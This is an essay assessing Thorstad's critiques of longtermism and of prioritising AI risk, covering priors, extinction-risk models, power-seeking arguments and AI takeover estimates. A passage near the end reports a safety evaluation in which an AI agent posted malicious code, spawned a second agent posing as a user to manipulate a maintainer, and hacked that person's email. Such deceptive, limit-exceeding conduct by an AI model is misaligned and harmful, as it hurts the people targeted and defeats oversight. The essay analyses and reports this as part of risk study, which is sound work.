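They compared this to checking a book for errors. If you know that one of its 50 sentences is false, and 49 turn out to be true, the last must be false. If you don't know that there is any error, 49 true sentences are evidence that the author was careful, so you should be more confident in the last one. Thorstad thinks we are in the second position, because we have no independent evidence that something will destroy us this century.

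Whether he is right depends on how the risks are related. Suppose you give each of five independent threats a 2% chance of causing extinction, and then learn that four are harmless. Your total estimate falls from nearly 10% to 2%, and you can reasonably keep the fifth threat at 2% and focus all your remaining concern on it. To argue that the fifth estimate should also fall, Thorstad needs a further claim, such as that all five estimates came from the same unreliable way of guessing. That may be true, but we would have to show it.

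Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, describes how the pattern could arise even if everyone is reasonable. When you first hear of a possible threat, you might give it a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. If you could understand it fully, there might be a 90% chance that you would lower your estimate to 1%, and a 10% chance that you would raise it to 91%. Weighted by their chances, these average to 10%, so 10% is the right estimate until you learn more. So you may be right to work on a threat even though you expect it to turn out to be minor.

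Garfinkel thinks this may explain much of the concern about AI. When he wrote, the evidence on AI included loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of programs that played video games, whereas climate scientists had tested models and historical data. He noted that even if the risk from AI was small, it was hard to see how anyone could become confident of that.

Weak evidence doesn't show that a risk is small, but it doesn't justify starting from an estimate of 10% either. A commenter on Thorstad's *Blog update* observed that people who know very little about a risk tend to choose a number between 1% and 90%, although slim evidence is also compatible with numbers far below 1%. Garfinkel says he starts with a low estimate and needs arguments to raise it. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that his whole disagreement with effective altruists is about these starting points, and that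 he doesn't know how to resolve it.

### What extra effort can buy

Spending money on even a large risk may be a poor use of it if we can't do much about the risk. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed MacAskill's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, writes that effective altruists largely agree that we should try to shape the long-term future "if possible", and that the difficulty is whether we can. Thorstad doesn't list tractability, or how much we can do about a problem, as a theme of Part 3, but cluelessness and inscrutability both tend to reduce it.

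Cluelessness reduces tractability because our efforts might backfire. If a grant has a 55% chance of lowering a risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only one in ten million. If we can't even estimate those percentages, we can't tell whether the grant helps. Thorstad's example is the $30 million or more that effective altruists put into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. He suggests they may instead have funded a company that will build dangerous systems.

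Inscrutability makes it hard to learn from our mistakes. A malaria charity can count deaths and change its methods, but someone trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe may never find out whether a project worked. But early research into a poorly understood problem can be unusually valuable, because there is so much to learn. MacAskill recommends learning more, keeping options open, and taking "robustly good actions", whose benefits are beyond dispute.

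Thorstad doubts that we would recognise a good option if we found one. He asked Pierson and Gibert to imagine a foundation that stopped feeding people during the Great Depression so that it could help future generations. They suggested it might have tried to prevent the Second World War. He replied that few Americans saw the war coming and many wealthy Americans then favoured eugenics, so the foundation might well have funded it instead.

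The example is a fair warning to private donors, but it applies less to governments, which can act on a larger scale and over a longer period. Congress, for instance, paid for the asteroid survey. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

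## What do these criticisms imply for the priority of AI risk?

The demandingness objection concerns how much we should give rather than which causes we should give to, so it has little bearing on the priority of AI risk. Neutrality about creating happy people matters more, because it changes how much we should value the future lives that preventing extinction would make possible. The inscrutability objection casts doubt on the probability estimates used to argue for prioritizing AI risk. Thorstad also argues separately that preventing extinction may be worth surprisingly little, even if the danger is as great as longtermists fear.

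### What neutrality leaves in place

If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next few years, the expected death toll among the 8 billion people now alive is 80 million. Setiya can count all of these deaths. He would leave out only the people who might have lived later, which on his figures makes any reduction in extinction risk about a thousand times less valuable.

Someone who accepts neutrality should therefore care less about tiny reductions in the risk of extinction and relatively more about preventing miserable futures, such as one where a dictator uses AI to oppress billions of people.

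An AI takeover is harder to classify. MacAskill writes that "AI agents would continue civilisation" afterwards (quoted in Eli Lifland's *My take on What We Owe the Future*, elifland 2022). For a totalist, the value of that future depends largely on whether the machines' lives would be good. On Setiya's view, happy machines would not make the world better, and the loss would mainly be whatever happened to us.

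### More danger, same value

Thorstad sets out his own argument in *High risk, low reward*. He grants his opponents totalism and expected value maximisation, and starts from a model that the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* attributes to Toby Ord and Adamczewski. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Let r be the probability of extinction in each century, and v the value of each century that humanity survives. The model assumes that both stay constant. The expected value of the future is then

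v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, this is 4v. If r is 0.1%, it is 999v.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting any later century. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we do survive, we get this century, worth v, and still have the future ahead of us, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain is therefore

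fr × v/r = fv

A higher risk gives us more to prevent, but it also makes us less likely to reach later centuries, and the two effects cancel exactly. If we cut a 20% risk by a tenth, our chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Surviving is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If we cut a 2% risk by a tenth, our chance of survival rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v.

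If we compare equal cuts in percentage points, a high risk makes prevention less valuable. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when r is 20% and 0.5v when r is 2%. Using equal cuts addresses the objection that it may seem unfair to compare a cut of two percentage points with a cut of 0.2 percentage points.

A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, but a realistic project would cut the total risk by a much smaller fraction, perhaps one in a million. If a century is worth 10 billion lives, that project is worth 10,000 lives. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, the project is more cost-effective than bed nets only if it costs less than $50 million. Preventing extinction could still be a good use of money, but it would have to compete with other causes on cost-effectiveness.

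Thorstad tries assumptions that make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v. If each century's value stays constant but we could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in every century, we would gain only about 0.56v.

### If the danger passes

The result changes greatly if the risk falls. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is then worth 20v, which is 200 times as much as before.

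The gain depends on how soon and how far the risk falls. The following table gives the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
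| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

(At one point Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.)

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and she can expect a long life if she survives it, she should try hard to survive. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

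The danger might pass soon if humanity becomes wiser, as Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI and engineered pathogens worry about technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, when they often spend too little because each country would rather let the others pay.

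Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth would have much trouble with a few colonists on Mars.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a further argument, that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. He thinks this argument raises too many questions for one paper. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), likewise rejects only the arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large gap when judging how much priority AI risk deserves, since many longtermists expect AI to end the time of perils.

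### Is a small chance of lasting safety enough?

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes risks that continue for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition. If we survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, we may not face that danger again every century. The reply puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%, though its author admits this is a subjective judgement.

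Even a 5% chance that the risk falls sharply after this century would matter a lot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it falls to 0.1% per century and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.1v, or 11 times the original figure. If the lower risk were one in a million per century, the gain would be about 1,000v.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes this reasoning much further. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, the expected number is 10^48. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10^20 then adds 10^28 lives in expectation. Dividing that by 100 to allow for Thorstad's model still leaves 10^26, which barely strengthens the case for bed nets.

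Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would often make preventing extinction astronomically valuable. But he thinks the probability could be lower still, because the hypothesis requires extinction risk, which has recently risen, to fall almost to zero and stay there. New technologies and reckless leaders might bring the danger back every few centuries. He also wants longtermists to reduce their estimates of the value of preventing extinction for several reasons. They might take off a few orders of magnitude because the danger may not pass, another because their moral theory may be wrong, and another because the future may be bad.

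A reduction of ten orders of magnitude would still leave 10^18 lives in the last example, so this answer works only if we also reject the figure of 10^52 or give it a far smaller probability. Thorstad also can't easily dismiss the remaining chance as too small to act on, because he is sympathetic to fanaticism.

Thorstad is right that we need some reason to expect the risk to fall sharply after this century, but his starting probability of one in a million also seems too low for a possibility we understand so poorly. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the risk per century can't have been anywhere near 20% for most of that time. If it has recently jumped, it would not be very surprising for it to fall again. A return to Ord's natural level of one in 10,000 after this century would make the same effort worth 200v.

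### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad's work on AI is relevant to both the danger from AI and its potential to protect us from other risks, because a system that could protect us from all of them would probably also be able to take over. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that AI systems are less likely than many people think to improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than we are.

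In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), he turns to the argument that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He separates three claims:

Claim 1: More power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.

Claim 2: A wide range of intelligent agents would seek power.

Claim 3: They would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

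Only the third amounts to an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. There are 24 ways to rank the four states. Shutdown ranks first in 6 of them and a state in the room ranks first in the other 18, so in this sense most goals favour staying switched on.

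Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, one of them ranks first in 100 out of every 103 rankings. The counting argument would then imply that we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we answer that a sensible agent would see those 100 states as much the same, we concede that counting states doesn't predict what agents will do.

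The count also leaves out where values come from. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but someone who wants to help her doesn't have that preference by luck. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system with reasonable training would likewise learn that disempowering humanity is wrong.

These are good objections to treating the theorems as proof of danger. His optimism about training has weaker support. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently when something prevents it from reaching its goal.

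*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a worrying example from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It created a second agent that posed as a user to win over the person who maintained the code, and it hacked that person's email. This supports the second claim much more than the third, but it shows that an AI that can discuss morality won't necessarily behave well.

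### Three per cent or thirty-five?

Lifland, by contrast, criticises MacAskill for putting the risk too low. In an endnote, MacAskill estimates a chance of around 3% that misaligned AI (AI with goals its designers didn't intend) will take over this century. Lifland's estimate is 35%, though he says that further reflection could move it anywhere from 10% to 90%.

He reaches 35% by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. They follow a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

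| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| We can build AI capable of planning and gaining power by 2100 | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

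MacAskill and Lifland disagree about whether transformative AI (AI that changes the world dramatically) will arrive by 2100, but they disagree even more about how dangerous it would be. Lifland puts the chance of its arrival by then at 80%, and infers that MacAskill puts it at about 33%. If it arrives, MacAskill's numbers imply about a 9% chance of takeover, and Lifland's imply about 44%.

Thorstad could point to Lifland's figures as an example of inscrutability. If we put each step at 50%, the answer falls to under 2%, and we have no record of similar events to help us judge which numbers are better. Lifland has some support from other forecasters in Samotsvety, a group he belongs to, which gave an average of 25% by 2100. But forecasters who rely on the same arguments may make the same mistakes.

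He also worries that MacAskill's readers will feel misled if they join the effective altruism movement and find that most people there consider AI the biggest longtermist priority. This is a fair complaint about a book meant to introduce them to the movement.

### What has changed by late 2026

Experts have since given much more urgent warnings. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By "takeover" he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that we could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

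Christiano put the chance of AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the three-year chance near 50%, assuming AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so we can't easily dismiss him as an outsider who doesn't understand the technology. His figures are still judgements about an event that has never happened, though we will at least learn within a few years whether the danger came as soon as he feared.

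The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains that this means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

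The two statements may be compatible. AI could be doing much of the research while the research gets harder, so that overall progress stays steady. The singularity hypothesis, however, requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. DeepMind's October findings therefore give Thorstad some support, though Kavukcuoglu's remarks make it risky to assume that the steady pace will last. Even a slower pace would not rule out a takeover.

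### Protecting people alive today

We don't need to accept longtermism to worry about AI risk. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano also said an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. If he is even roughly right, preventing such an accident is in our own interest.

Thorstad accepts this kind of reasoning and finds even a 1% chance of extinction this century terrifying. In *High risk, low reward*, he allows that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and says his models do little to challenge such efforts.

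A 1% chance of extinction within a few years means 80 million deaths in expectation. A billion dollars spent on bed nets would save 200,000 people. The same money spent on AI safety would save as many in expectation if it removed one four-hundredth of the risk. If the chance of extinction is only 0.01%, the money would have to remove a quarter of the risk, which is much less plausible.

Future people don't appear in this calculation, so neutrality and the time of perils don't affect it. Inscrutability still matters because we need to know whether the danger is closer to 1% or 0.01%. Cluelessness also matters because a grant might backfire.

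The two ways of arguing for AI safety can also lead to different policies. People alive today might benefit from AI, for example through new medicines, so a long delay would be bad for them. A totalist who expects a vast future could still accept a century's delay in return for a slightly better chance of survival. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead before that delay ended, so someone who cares only about them could not accept it.
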